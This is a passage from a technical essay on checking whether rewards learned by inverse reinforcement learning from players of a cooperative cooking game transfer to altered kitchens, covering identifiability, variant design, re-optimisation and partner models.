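The toy kitchen has the same weakness. If it were ten times larger, so that sharing and cooking both took 40 steps, and the players still shared 16.1 per cent of their onions, each player's β would have to be ten times as high as in the table, about 90.5 for the mildly generous player and 33 for the one who dislikes sharing. If a second version then shortened sharing by one step, the mildly generous player would share 16.3 per cent of the time and the one who dislikes sharing 15.8 per cent. With about 3,000 traces, the standard error of a sharing rate near 16 per cent is 0.7 percentage points even if every trace is independent, which is too large to tell the two players apart. The second kitchen could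 still identify the reward in principle, but doing so would take tens of thousands of traces.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping changes that hide in one environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, like a plane in ordinary space, and a second environment has its own. A change that lies near both planes is hard to detect in either. If the planes meet at a wide angle, only a constant can lie near both. Let θ be the relevant angle between the two (the second "principal angle", because the first is always zero, on account of the constant), and let ε̂ be the largest amount by which either demonstrator falls short of optimal under the fitted reward. The regret in any new environment is then at most

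ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the game and on the players' randomness. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times looser.

The researchers' simulated test agrees with the direction of the theorem. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one with a wind from the north and the other with a wind from the east, and the researchers varied the strength of the wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the rewards learned under them transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls. The test used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations, while the whole kitchen study had 2,958 short traces.

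The formula is too loose to give a useful number for a real kitchen. Under the randomness that maximum-entropy IRL assumes, the bound contains a factor exp(2Rβ/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 485 million. The factor grows with β, which is higher for more careful players, so the guarantee is weaker for them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case conditions and that the constants may be improvable.

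Another theorem covers the usual case, in which a tester has only one environment. A reward learned there transfers with limited regret to environments close enough to the original, but this closeness requirement is demanding. The paper's inequality bounds the angle between two environments by the size of the change in transition probabilities, multiplied by a factor. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 9 times the square root of the number of states per action. Closing a passage changes some probabilities from 1 to 0, and for any kitchen of realistic size the inequality then allows every possible angle. A tester can still calculate the angle directly, since the rules of the game are known, but cannot assume that moving one counter is a small change.

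Villin and colleagues recently split the regret in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, so more play in those environments does not reduce it. They measured the effect on randomly generated decision problems with 20 states and five actions, giving each method 100 demonstrations and testing it in 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten available training environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, the worst-case regret (multiplied by 100) was 18.2 for a reward learned from just one of them and 3.2 for a reward learned by rotating through all ten.

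Behaviour cloning from one environment scored 15.1, so the reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying. The reward also did worse in a second set of environments that differed more unevenly, scoring 24.4 against 20.0 for copying. These problems are abstract, and the reward had a free value for every state and action, which is close to the worst case for ambiguity. A reward built on a few sensible features should do better. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a learned reward is automatically safer to carry to a new game than copied behaviour.

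### What a tester with one kitchen can do

All of these theorems assume conditions that an experiment with people meets only partly. The first is that the transition function is known or can be estimated from enough play. The layouts and rules are known, and so was the second chef's behaviour in the kitchen study, because that chef was a program. With two human players, the partner's behaviour has to be estimated from recordings, and Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test is very sensitive to small errors in the transitions.

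The theorems also assume that β is known. In the toy model, w can be anything below 1 until somebody fixes β in the same units as the reward for cooking. The theorems further assume that players are close to optimal for their own reward, apart from noise of the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues remark that people rarely fit this description perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, extend their bounds to players who don't fit it, but with an extra error that grows as players move further from it. A newcomer to a 60-second cooking game makes systematic mistakes, such as forgetting that the bridge exists, and a reward fitted to that behaviour will give sharing a low value.

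The training game may contain some of the missing information, because β would be easier to estimate from choices that don't involve generosity. Suppose the toy kitchen also offered two routes to the player's own pot, one of four steps and one of six. The log-odds of taking the shorter one would be β(1/4 − 1/6) = β/12. The mildly generous player would take it 68 per cent of the time, the careful one 99.6 per cent and the careless one 57 per cent. A tester who knew β could then work out w from the sharing rate. This assumes that each player is as careful about routes as about sharing, which is plausible but needs checking.

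Restricting the form of the reward is another way to resolve the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues note that if the true reward depends only on the state, one environment can identify it up to a constant, under the same condition on the effects of actions that they require for two discount factors. The reward that Oliveira and colleagues fitted has this form, but the players' own reward may not. A player might put an onion on the bridge because she wants the other chef to have it, which is a preference about states, or because she enjoys giving, which is a preference about actions. A state-only reward treats the second motive as if it were the first.

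Hao and colleagues use a different restriction, one economists have long relied on. They fix the average reward in every state under some reference policy, for instance by assuming that waiting always has a reward of zero. In the example of the two passages, this excludes the shaped reward, under which waiting on the first square of the left passage has a reward of -1. But the assumption has to be true. If a player feels awkward standing still while the other chef calls for help, waiting is not worth zero to that player, and the learned reward will carry that error into the next kitchen.

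The transfer test also loses some accuracy because it learns the reward first and then solves the new environment, so errors from the first stage carry into the second. In their main result, Hao and colleagues reduce these errors by solving both problems at once, and their experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. The transfer test cannot do this because it freezes the reward first to keep researchers from fooling themselves.

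If neither restriction is convincing, it is sensible to keep several rewards. A tester can refit with different assumed values of β, reference policies and starting weights, keep every reward that reproduces the recorded play about equally well, and derive decisions from each. If all the rewards lead to the same decision in a variant, the ambiguity does not matter there. Skalse and colleagues propose this standard for judging whether a data source is good enough. If the rewards lead to different decisions, a result from any single one is partly luck, and these variants are the ones worth building if the tester can also watch people play them.

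## Choosing the new versions of the game

Testing on a new version of the game can show that a learned reward is wrong only if another explanation of the same play predicts a different decision in that version. A kitchen can fail this condition even if it looks new to every player.

### Variants that separate the candidates

The three players of the toy model all share 16 per cent of their onions when sharing and cooking each take four steps, although they value sharing very differently. The table gives their predicted sharing rates in four altered kitchens, with the formula and each player's β unchanged.

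| Kitchen | Steps to share, s | Steps to cook, c | Mildly generous (w = 0.27) | Careful (w = 0.9) | Dislikes sharing (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | 4 | 4 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Both routes doubled | 8 | 8 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Sharing route halved | 2 | 4 | 26% | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Sharing route doubled | 8 | 4 | 12% | nearly 0% | 22% |
| Cooking route doubled | 4 | 8 | 37% | nearly 100% | 22% |

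Doubling both routes makes the kitchen much larger but doesn't help tell the players apart, because it halves every reward per step and so moves the log-odds of sharing from −1.65 to −0.83 for all three. Doubling only the sharing route does distinguish them, as halving it did. The player who dislikes sharing becomes more likely to share than the mildly generous one, because the longer walk spreads the unpleasant result over more steps.

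Some algebra shows which variants are worth building. Every reward that fits the training game satisfies β(1 − w) = 6.6, and substituting this into the formula gives

ln(P(share) / P(cook)) = −6.6/s + β(1/s − 1/c)

The first term is the same for all the candidates. They differ only in β, which has no effect when s equals c. If the two routes in the training game had unequal lengths, the same algebra would rule out any variant that kept their ratio, however much the distances changed.

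The doubled kitchen can still distinguish a reward from a habit, though it cannot show which of the three rewards is right. All three predict that players will share 30 per cent of their onions there, whereas a player who shares 16 per cent out of habit, whatever the layout, would keep sharing 16 per cent. The 30 per cent also depends on the model's choice rule, so if real players shared at some other rate, that rule might be wrong rather than any of the rewards.

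The general procedure has four steps.

1. List the candidates: every reward that fits the training game, plus rivals that involve no reward, such as a cloned policy or the rule that the chef always cooks.
2. Work out what each candidate predicts in each proposed variant, by re-optimising for the rewards and running the cloned policy as it is.
3. Keep the variants where the predictions differ by more than the noise in the new recordings.
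4. Write the predictions down before anybody plays.

The third step depends on how many choices the tester can record. The careful player is easy to rule out in any of the last three kitchens. It is harder to tell the mildly generous player from the one who dislikes sharing. Their rates differ by 18 percentage points when the sharing route is halved but by only 10 when it is doubled, so the tester needs three to four times as many choices with the doubled route for the same confidence.

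### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example in the kitchen | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and effort | Move the bridge or the onion store | Whether the reward is tied to old routes, and how it trades benefit against time |
| Transition rules | An onion left on the bridge vanishes before the other chef can take it | Whether players value giving the onion or the other chef having it |
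| Payoffs and stakes | Pay players for each soup | How much sharing is worth against a known quantity |
| Partner's need or behaviour | Give the other chef a nearby onion store, or stop its calls for help | Whether sharing depends on being useful or on being asked |
| The task | Replace onions with money | Whether the value exists outside the kitchen |

Each new version should ideally make only one kind of change, since a failure after several changes has several possible causes. A reward can respond usefully to a change only if its inputs reflect that change or its effects. The reward that Oliveira and colleagues fitted has no input for points, pay or calls for help, so on its own it predicts that tripling the points for a soup or silencing the other chef will not change what players want. If people did change their behaviour, the reward would have failed, and the tester would know which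 input was missing.

Changing the rules of the bridge would separate two of the features that got a higher value in the Latino players' reward, an onion on the bridge and an onion in the other chef's hands. In the training game, an onion left on the bridge usually ends up in the other chef's hands. If onions on the bridge vanished, a player who cares about the other chef's soup would have no reason to leave one there, but a player who enjoys the gesture itself might still do so.

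Changing the payoffs is especially useful because it can let a tester find w without knowing β, which measures how careful the player is. Suppose the toy game pays a bonus b for each shared onion, in the same units as the reward for cooking. With both routes at four steps, the log-odds of sharing become β(w + b − 1)/4, which is zero when b = 1 − w. The tester can therefore find the bonus at which the player shares half the time and calculate w from it. That bonus is 0.73 for the mildly generous player, 0.10 for the careful one and 2 for the one who dislikes sharing.

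Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) turned this idea into a theorem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They split a person's reward into a lasting part, which she brings to every task, and a known part specific to the task. When she parks a car, for example, courtesy to other drivers is lasting and getting into the space is specific to the task. They then imagined a learner that can design tasks freely. In every state of the designed task, the person can either stay put or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known reward to each state and observes whether she stays. If she does, the lasting reward for that state plus the added amount is at least zero.

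Each task halves the range in which the lasting reward can lie, so if it starts between −1 and 1, seven tasks narrow it to a range about 0.016 wide. The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each task tests all of them at once. The proof assumes that the person always chooses perfectly, so with real players each task would need many choices. It also assumes that the added reward doesn't change the lasting part, but a player who enjoys giving may enjoy it less once she is rewarded for it.

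The same paper shows that a separating variant exists in principle. If two rewards depend only on the state and do not simply differ by a constant, some combination of transitions and payoffs makes the best decisions differ. But if the learner doesn't choose the tasks and they keep repeating, it can copy the first demonstration without making a mistake or learning anything more about the reward. A long run of passes in similar kitchens is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward will carry over.

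### The six altered kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues built six new layouts by moving the player, the onion store and the counters to change how much effort it takes to share an onion. Sharing takes fewer steps than cooking in layouts 1, 2 and 3, more in layouts 4 and 6, and about the same number in layout 5. The researchers then applied the rewards learned in the original kitchen to all six layouts with no further training.

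Varying relative effort was a sensible choice, since the toy model shows that the ratio of the two routes separates the candidates. But sharing was already the shorter option in the original kitchen, and it remains so in layouts 1 to 3. These layouts can still be informative if the ratio changed a good deal, but the researchers say only which route is longer and don't give the exact ratio. Layouts 4 and 6 are more demanding tests because they reverse the trade-off. Layout 5 is also useful because its two routes are equal, unlike those in the original.

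All six belong to the first row of the table. The researchers describe no change to the points for a soup, the pay, the length of the round or the way the second chef behaves. They do suggest paying players by the soup in a future study, and they note that their game offers only one clear way to be altruistic. Their one change of task is to a game about giving away money, which has no kitchen. Changes to rules, stakes and partners would fall between rearranging the counters and switching to a wholly different game, and they would be easy to make in software.

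The researchers also did not choose the six layouts by comparing candidate rewards. They fitted only one reward per group, so they could compare the two groups in every layout but not several rewards that fit the same group equally well. Refitting each reward a few times and looking for layouts where the refitted rewards give different predictions would have shown which of the six were worth testing with people.

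### Choosing environments by algorithm

When there are many possible kitchens, a tester can search for informative ones automatically. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives a rule for this based on regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy. The learner keeps a set of plausible rewards, each with a probability. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across those rewards. It then selects the environment where that regret is highest, gets a demonstration there, updates the probabilities and repeats.

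In the toy model, suppose the tester thinks the three rewards equally likely. When the sharing route is halved, sharing is worth 0.45 per step to the careful player and cooking 0.25, while the other two players do better by cooking. Always cooking has the lowest average regret, about 0.067 per step, because it loses 0.20 if the careful player's reward is the true one and nothing otherwise. When the cooking route is doubled instead, the average is about 0.033. When the sharing route is doubled, cooking is best under all three rewards, so the regret is zero and a tester following the rule would never choose that kitchen. Yet the predicted sharing rates there differ, at 12, nearly 0 and 22 per cent.

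This suits a tester who wants a reward good enough to act on. Kleine Buening and colleagues intended it that way, since they saw no point in settling details of the reward that never affect a good decision. But a tester who wants to know whether players like or dislike sharing needs those details, and should compare predicted rates as well as best decisions.

Their first experiment used a maze with three goal squares and some lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator had no reason to walk further. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no solution, so demonstrations in those mazes gave no information.

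The second experiment is closer to a transfer test. For each of four simulated control tasks, the researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 separate ones for testing, by adding walls to a maze or changing gravity and the shape of a simulated body. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained a fresh policy on the learned reward in every test environment and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. In the maze, rewards learned in environments chosen by the rule scored 71, compared with 53 for randomly chosen environments and 52 for a single environment. In a swimming task, the scores were 69, 53 and 44.

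In the other two tasks, a hopping body and a running one, random choice scored 56 and 40, slightly ahead of the rule's 52 and 35, although the margins of error overlap. A single environment scored 34 and 16, so most of the gain in these tasks came from having several environments at all. A tester who cannot run the regret calculation loses little by picking varied kitchens by hand.

In the swimming task, behaviour cloning scored 130 in the test environments, better than the expert and far better than any learned reward. The changes to gravity and body shape hardly affected the copied way of swimming, so these variants could not show any advantage of learning a reward. Running a cloned policy through each proposed variant first would expose this problem and take little compute.

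### Whether any agent can play the variant

If an agent does badly in a new kitchen, the learned reward may be wrong, or the kitchen may be too hard for the agent. Several research groups have measured how well agents do in unfamiliar kitchens using the game's own points as the reward, so any poor results they found come from the second problem alone.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, trained agents for about 400 million steps on automatically generated kitchens and tested them on the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed. Their best method, in which a second program learned to design the training kitchens, produced agents that scored an average of 13 points, less than one soup is worth, and delivered at least two soups in only 14.6 per cent of games. Agents of the same design that had trained on the five test kitchens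 scored 217. About a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to solve.

The researchers also made 32 test kitchens by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple layouts. Rotating a kitchen doesn't change the best strategy, so a competent agent should score about the same. The best method's scores ranged from 4.7 in one group of squeezed kitchens to 31.5 in medium-sized ones, which suggests that the agents had learned particular spatial patterns. A tester can check a learned reward in a similar way. Mirroring a kitchen shouldn't change the sharing rate that a sensible reward predicts, so a change suggests that one of the reward's inputs depends on absolute directions or positions.

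Results are more encouraging in work that stays closer to the original kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a generator that strips one of the five original kitchens down to walls and floor, puts back a set of onions, plates, pots and serving squares where at least one player can reach them, and then adds a second set elsewhere. Its forerunner, *InfiniteKitchen*, reports that practising in many such kitchens made agents better with new partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens, and when paired with a simulated human partner, its agents outscored the alternatives in all five unseen test kitchens. But when Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the agents from the cross-environment study and tested them in the 32 transformed kitchens, the average score was 0.46.

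These agents faced a harder problem than agents in a transfer test, which may train in each variant before anyone examines their decisions. The score of 217 shows that such training works. The low scores are a reason to re-optimise in every variant instead of expecting one policy to cover them all. A tester can also train an agent on the game's own points in each variant. If that agent delivers no soup, the variant cannot be used to judge the learned reward.

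A new partner can cause the same confusion. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and then paired them with one another. In one of the original kitchens, the average score fell from 163 with a copy to 59 with a stranger. When agents started their practice games from states that had come up in games between strangers, still practising only with their own copies, the score with strangers rose to 140. Most of the failure had come from unfamiliar situations rather than from disagreement about how to cooperate.

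Gessler and colleagues later built kitchens in which cooperation itself is difficult. For instance, only one player may be able to see which recipe to cook, and the recipe changes at random. In one of these kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points, agents scored 194 when paired with copies of themselves and −30 with unfamiliar partners. None of the methods the researchers tried closed the gap. Such a kitchen is a poor choice for testing altruism, because a player who doesn't help may not know what her partner needs.

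The tester should also confirm that every variant can be solved. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark with 20 kitchens for AI models that work from images, includes a scripted player for this purpose, and every kitchen has at least one recorded delivery. The five models completed between 7.5 and 35 per cent of the orders. The two best models beat the script, so its score shows that the orders are achievable but is not the highest possible score.

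### Keeping variants back

A variant is no longer a fair test once anybody has used it to improve the reward, even if nobody fitted the reward to demonstrations from it. Suppose a researcher fits a reward, tries it in a new kitchen, sees the agent walk in circles, removes the feature responsible and tries again. The researcher has now used the new kitchen to choose the reward. The same problem arises if the researcher chooses the number of training loops, the value of β or the starting weights by looking at results in the variant. Trying several feature sets also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If five sets each have an independent one in ten chance of doing so, the chance that at least one passes is 41 per cent.

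Oliveira and colleagues chose features partly by training results, which is legitimate if those results came only from the original kitchen. They do not say whether they had already seen how the rewards performed in the six layouts. The features and layouts are at least the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2025 article.

A tester who needs to see some variants during development can divide them into two sets, one for development and one to open only after freezing everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues did something similar with their 20 and 10 environments. The two sets must be truly separate. With the 32 transformed kitchens, agents trained on rearranged versions of the five original kitchens had in effect seen the test, and they failed on layouts from elsewhere.

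Generators allow a stricter procedure, in which the tester publishes the frozen reward, the candidates and the rule for selecting variants before generating any kitchens. This prevents anyone from tuning a feature to the test kitchens. The tester then draws the kitchens and discards those that have no solution or on which the candidates agree.

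## Getting decisions out of the fixed reward

A frozen reward gives a number to any situation in a variant, but the tester still has to work out what an agent with that reward would do there. The method they use can change the result as much as the reward can.

### What has to stay the same

Keeping the reward fixed requires freezing both the reward network's weights and the code that computes its 18 inputs, because redefining an input, such as the shortest path to the stove, changes the reward.

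Rescaling can have a similar effect. Oliveira and colleagues rescale rewards between a minimum and a maximum before averaging them along a path. If rewards in the original kitchen run from 0 to 4, a situation worth 2 becomes 0.5. If a new kitchen contains a square worth −4 and the tester recalculates the minimum, the same situation becomes 0.75.

The best decision also depends on when the episode ends. Suppose holding an onion is worth 0.1 per timestep and putting it in the pot is worth 1. If the episode ends when the chef lets go of the onion, as the traces in the kitchen study do, she does best to carry it until the last moment. If the round continues and she can fetch another onion about every eight timesteps, she does better to put each one in the pot immediately.

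The discount factor must also stay the same, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor used in fitting. If the method fitted a shaped reward with γ₁ and the tester solves the variant with γ₂, each path keeps a leftover term:

(γ₁ − γ₂) Σₜ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

In the kitchen with two passages, the first square of the left passage had a potential of 10 and γ was 0.9. Stepping left earned an extra 9, and the next step lost 10. With γ = 0.99, that loss is worth 9.9 at the junction, so going left loses 0.9 overall. Serving the soup is worth only 0.4 more by the left passage (19.2) than by the right (18.8), so the agent now goes right even though the kitchen's layout is unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if a model of behaviour cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, it cannot guarantee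 transfer to a different discount factor.

If the tester predicts probabilities, β must stay fixed along with the reward. In the toy model, the mildly generous player has β = 9.05 and shares 26 per cent of her onions when the sharing route is halved. Resetting β to 1 while keeping the same reward changes the prediction to 47 per cent. An optimiser that always picks the best choice predicts 0 per cent, because cooking is still worth more per step.

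### Three ways to use a frozen reward

*Path scoring* requires no training. The tester takes a path through the variant, such as one from the onion store to the bridge, feeds each situation along it to the reward, and adds up or averages the results. Scoring a path to the pot the same way shows which of the two has the higher reward. Oliveira and colleagues used this method to judge their six new layouts. Their sharing ratio compares the average reward along a sharing path with the average along a cooking path. They say both paths came from participants' traces, but participants played only in the original kitchen, and they do not explain how they obtained paths for the new layouts.

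*Policy transfer* takes a policy trained in the old game, puts it in the variant and records what happens. It doesn't use the reward, so it shows only whether the old way of playing still works. Sometimes the old policy works well. In simulations by Villin and colleagues, a method called RIME trained a single policy to imitate demonstrators across varied environments. In one set of tests, its worst-case regret (multiplied by 100) was 4.9, far better than the 18.2 for a reward learned in one environment. In the set where the environments differed more unevenly, its regret was 24.5, about the same as for that reward.

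*Re-optimisation* trains a new policy for the variant:

1. Load the reward and switch off all updates to it.
2. Create a policy with random weights, since one that starts from the old policy may keep its habits.
3. Train the policy in the variant, with the frozen reward as its only signal.
4. Stop at a point chosen in advance.
5. Repeat from several sets of starting weights and record the decisions each time.

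The table shows how the procedures differ in the kitchen with the closed left passage. It compares a plain reward for serving soup with the shaped, action-dependent version, which gives 9 for trying to step left.

| Procedure | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score two paths: serve by the right, or wait | Serving wins, 10.6 to 0 | Serving wins, 10.6 to 0 |
| Run the old policy | Walks into the counter | Walks into the counter |
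| Re-optimise | Serves by the right | Walks into the counter for ever |

Only re-optimisation separates the sound reward from the faulty one. An agent takes the best path available, and under the shaped reward the best path is worth 90, and nobody thought to score it. Path scoring compares only the options that the tester has listed, and policy transfer shows what was best in the old kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues re-optimised in their game about giving away money, but they report no newly trained policy for the six kitchens. Their kitchen results therefore show the scores that the rewards give to sharing and cooking paths, but not what an agent with those rewards would do.

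Path scoring is still useful for finding faults. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward networks to predict the true reward in simple grid worlds, then fed them invented situations. One network's output differed significantly from the true reward, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward in both environments tested. The paper also describes another environment in which an agent with that reward would earn nothing. Re-optimising successfully in a few variants can therefore be luck, and testing the reward on odd situations as well takes little extra effort.

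### Adversarial IRL and the role of the action

The best-known re-optimisation experiments are those of Fu and colleagues, with the moved wall and the disabled ant. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains an agent against a classifier. The agent plays, and the classifier estimates whether each move came from the agent or the demonstrator. The agent then earns reward for moves that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator, and the two continue until the classifier can only guess. The classifier has a particular form:

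D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here D is the estimated probability that the move came from the demonstrator, π is the agent's policy, and f is a learned function. The agent's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so the agent maximises f plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. When the classifier can't tell the agent's moves from the demonstrator's, D is ½ and f equals log π(a | s). Then f only encodes the demonstrator's policy, which is useless in a new maze.

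Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The method keeps g as the reward and drops h, which absorbs the shaping, when the reward moves to a new environment. If g could also depend on the action, it could absorb all of f, including the shaping. A g that depends only on the state gives the same value to stepping left and stepping right from the same square, so any difference between them has to go into h, which depends on where each step leads. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward plus a constant when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) favours state-only rewards for a more general reason, because estimates of preferences about states depend less on the environment in which the demonstrator acted.

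The first test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy re-optimised under new transitions performed as well as possible. The action-dependent version did only slightly better than acting at random.

The maze and ant experiments also included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose classifier judges whole paths instead of single moves. Limiting its reward to states made little difference. It scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, compared with −40.2 and −44.8 when the reward could depend on actions. Both maze scores were worse than the copied policy's −29.9. GAN-GCL had trouble learning even the original tasks, so a state-only reward seems to help only if the fitting succeeds.

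The ant results also show why it helps to re-optimise on the true reward. With the same optimiser and the same altered body, optimising the true reward gave a score more than twice as high as optimising the learned one. The optimiser could evidently find a much better way of moving, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the learned reward.

Restricting the reward to states can worsen imitation when the demonstrator cares about actions. Fu and colleagues compared state-only and unrestricted rewards on imitation in an unchanged environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. The true reward there depends partly on the action, which may explain the gap.

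The proof also requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. For example, a cook who can step left or wait links the two squares where they could end up. A clock breaks the chain because no state can lead to either 30 or 29 seconds left in one step. A second chef who follows a fixed routine also breaks it.

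The traces end before the other chef can pick up a shared onion, so they may only weakly constrain the value that Oliveira and colleagues found for the other chef having an onion. This is the value that comes closest to concern for the other chef.

### Later evidence

Some later studies using adversarial IRL reported poor transfer. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) attributed this to the choice of optimiser. PPO, the algorithm Oliveira and colleagues used, learns only from the current policy's play. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old play, which makes it more efficient but, they argue, makes the learned reward less stable. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for re-optimising the policy.

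They tested the four combinations of the two algorithms in five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and re-optimising with SAC performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly with either algorithm used for re-optimising. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the original moved-wall maze but did worse than PPO followed by SAC in the other transfers. Since only the second optimiser differed, a tester who used PPO throughout might have blamed a good reward for the worse results.

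The theory in the same paper is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues claim that a state-only reward transfers whenever a matrix built from the demonstrator's movements between states has a certain rank, and that large random environments almost always meet this condition. The condition appears too weak. If a player's actions had no effect on where she went next, her choices would reveal nothing about her reward, yet the matrix could still have the required rank. Their random environments also allow a jump from almost any state to any other, whereas a chef moves one square at a time.

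The optimiser cannot be the whole explanation, because Villin and colleagues solved their small environments exactly and rewards learned in one environment still transferred badly. But those rewards could depend on the action, like the ones that failed in the maze. Together, the studies suggest that a reward learned in a single environment can transfer if the demonstrator's true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward has the same form and the optimiser is adequate. The main experiments met the first condition by design or came close to it, but nobody can guarantee that human players' true rewards depend only on the state.

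### When the optimiser is the problem

A weak optimiser may miss behaviour that the reward favours, and a strong one may find behaviour that the reward favours by mistake. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that frozen rewards can fail even in the environment where they were learned. They learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of short recordings while training an agent alongside it, then froze the reward and trained new agents from scratch. On HalfCheetah, training the original agent for longer made it run better but made the new agents worse. The researchers suspect that the longer runs produced almost only recordings of good running, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained agent.

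In a second environment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high values to places there by accident. Many of the new agents did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, each trained on a resampled set of comparisons, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

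These rewards were learned from comparisons, so the results may not carry over exactly to rewards learned from demonstrations. IRL's training loop gives some protection by lowering the reward of states that the agent visits too often, but it runs only in the training kitchen. A tester could fit several networks and average them before freezing the reward.

Longer training can also expose faults in a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies from new random starts on corrected rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic, with near-optimal results in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while learning the reward. They recommend using the same number of steps in both phases. That is sensible for getting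 a working policy, but in a transfer test it may hide a fault in the reward. It is safer to record the agent's decisions after several lengths of training and report any change.

The main control is to train an agent in the variant on a reward known to be right, with the same optimiser, settings and training time as for the learned reward. In simulation, this is the true reward. If the agent does well with it and badly with the learned reward, the learned reward is at fault. If it does badly with both, the comparison can't show whether the learned reward is at fault.

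A kitchen study has to test its optimiser on hand-written rewards whose best behaviour is obvious. One is the game's own points, which also serve to check that a variant is playable. But a chef who earns only her own points does best by never using the bridge, so this test would miss an optimiser that cannot learn to use it. A second reward tests for that by giving 10 for each onion the other chef takes from the bridge and nothing for soup. If the optimiser learns to cook under the first reward and share under the second, a failure to share under the learned reward is more likely to come from the reward itself.

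In a small kitchen, a tester can avoid most of the problem by calculating the best policy exactly. Suppose one chef can stand on any of 15 squares, face four directions and hold an onion or not. The bridge may also hold an onion or not, the pot holds zero to three onions, and the other chef has 60 possible situations. That makes 57,600 states, which an ordinary computer can handle. The same calculation can give choice probabilities for a fixed β, which PPO does not reliably provide.

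### The other cook

The best action also depends on what the second chef does, so re-optimisation needs a model of that chef. The tester can script the second chef, have it copy people's behaviour, or train both chefs.

A script is the easiest option to repeat. But if a variant moves the bridge away from the second chef's route, the script that Oliveira and colleagues used may never call for help, and the chef may never collect an onion left there. Before seeing any results, the tester should decide whether to keep the script unchanged or revise it so that it still does what it was meant to do.

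A partner cloned from human play is more realistic in the training kitchen. But using it in a variant means transferring a policy for the second chef, with the same risk that the chef walks into a new counter. Recording people in the variant would solve this, as long as the recordings are used only to model the partner and never to adjust the reward.

Training the second chef too lets both players adapt to the new layout, but the tester has to choose a reward for that chef. The same learned reward and the chef's own points are both reasonable choices, and they may lead to different behaviour. Multi-agent adversarial IRL learns a reward for each player. Two agents that train together can also settle into conventions specific to that pair, so the tester should repeat the training several times and check whether the rate of sharing is stable.

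The choice of partner can reverse a decision even when the reward stays fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward adds 0.27 for every timestep in which the other chef holds an onion. The other chef's store is 10 steps from the stove, and the bridge is four steps from it. If the other chef always fetches onions, it spends half its time carrying one, whether they come from the store or the bridge. Over 40 timesteps, the agent earns 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 whether it shares or not, although the other chef brings five onions to the stove with help and two without. Sharing takes time away from cooking, so the agent does not share. If the other chef instead waits at the bridge until somebody gives it an onion, the agent earns nothing from this term unless it shares.

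An agent rewarded for an onion lying on the bridge collects that reward at every timestep until the other chef picks the onion up, so it earns most when its partner leaves the onion there. The reward that Oliveira and colleagues fitted includes both features, but its network can combine them in more complicated ways, so these simple sums may not describe it. The traces stop before either effect could appear, so seeing one would require re-optimising the reward over a whole round.

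## Measuring the result against the right comparison

Oliveira and colleagues judged their rewards in the six altered kitchens by the sharing ratio alone. The calculation starts with the average learned reward r over the n timesteps of a path τ, rescaled between a minimum and a maximum:

ART(τ) = (1/n) Σₜ norm(r(sₜ))

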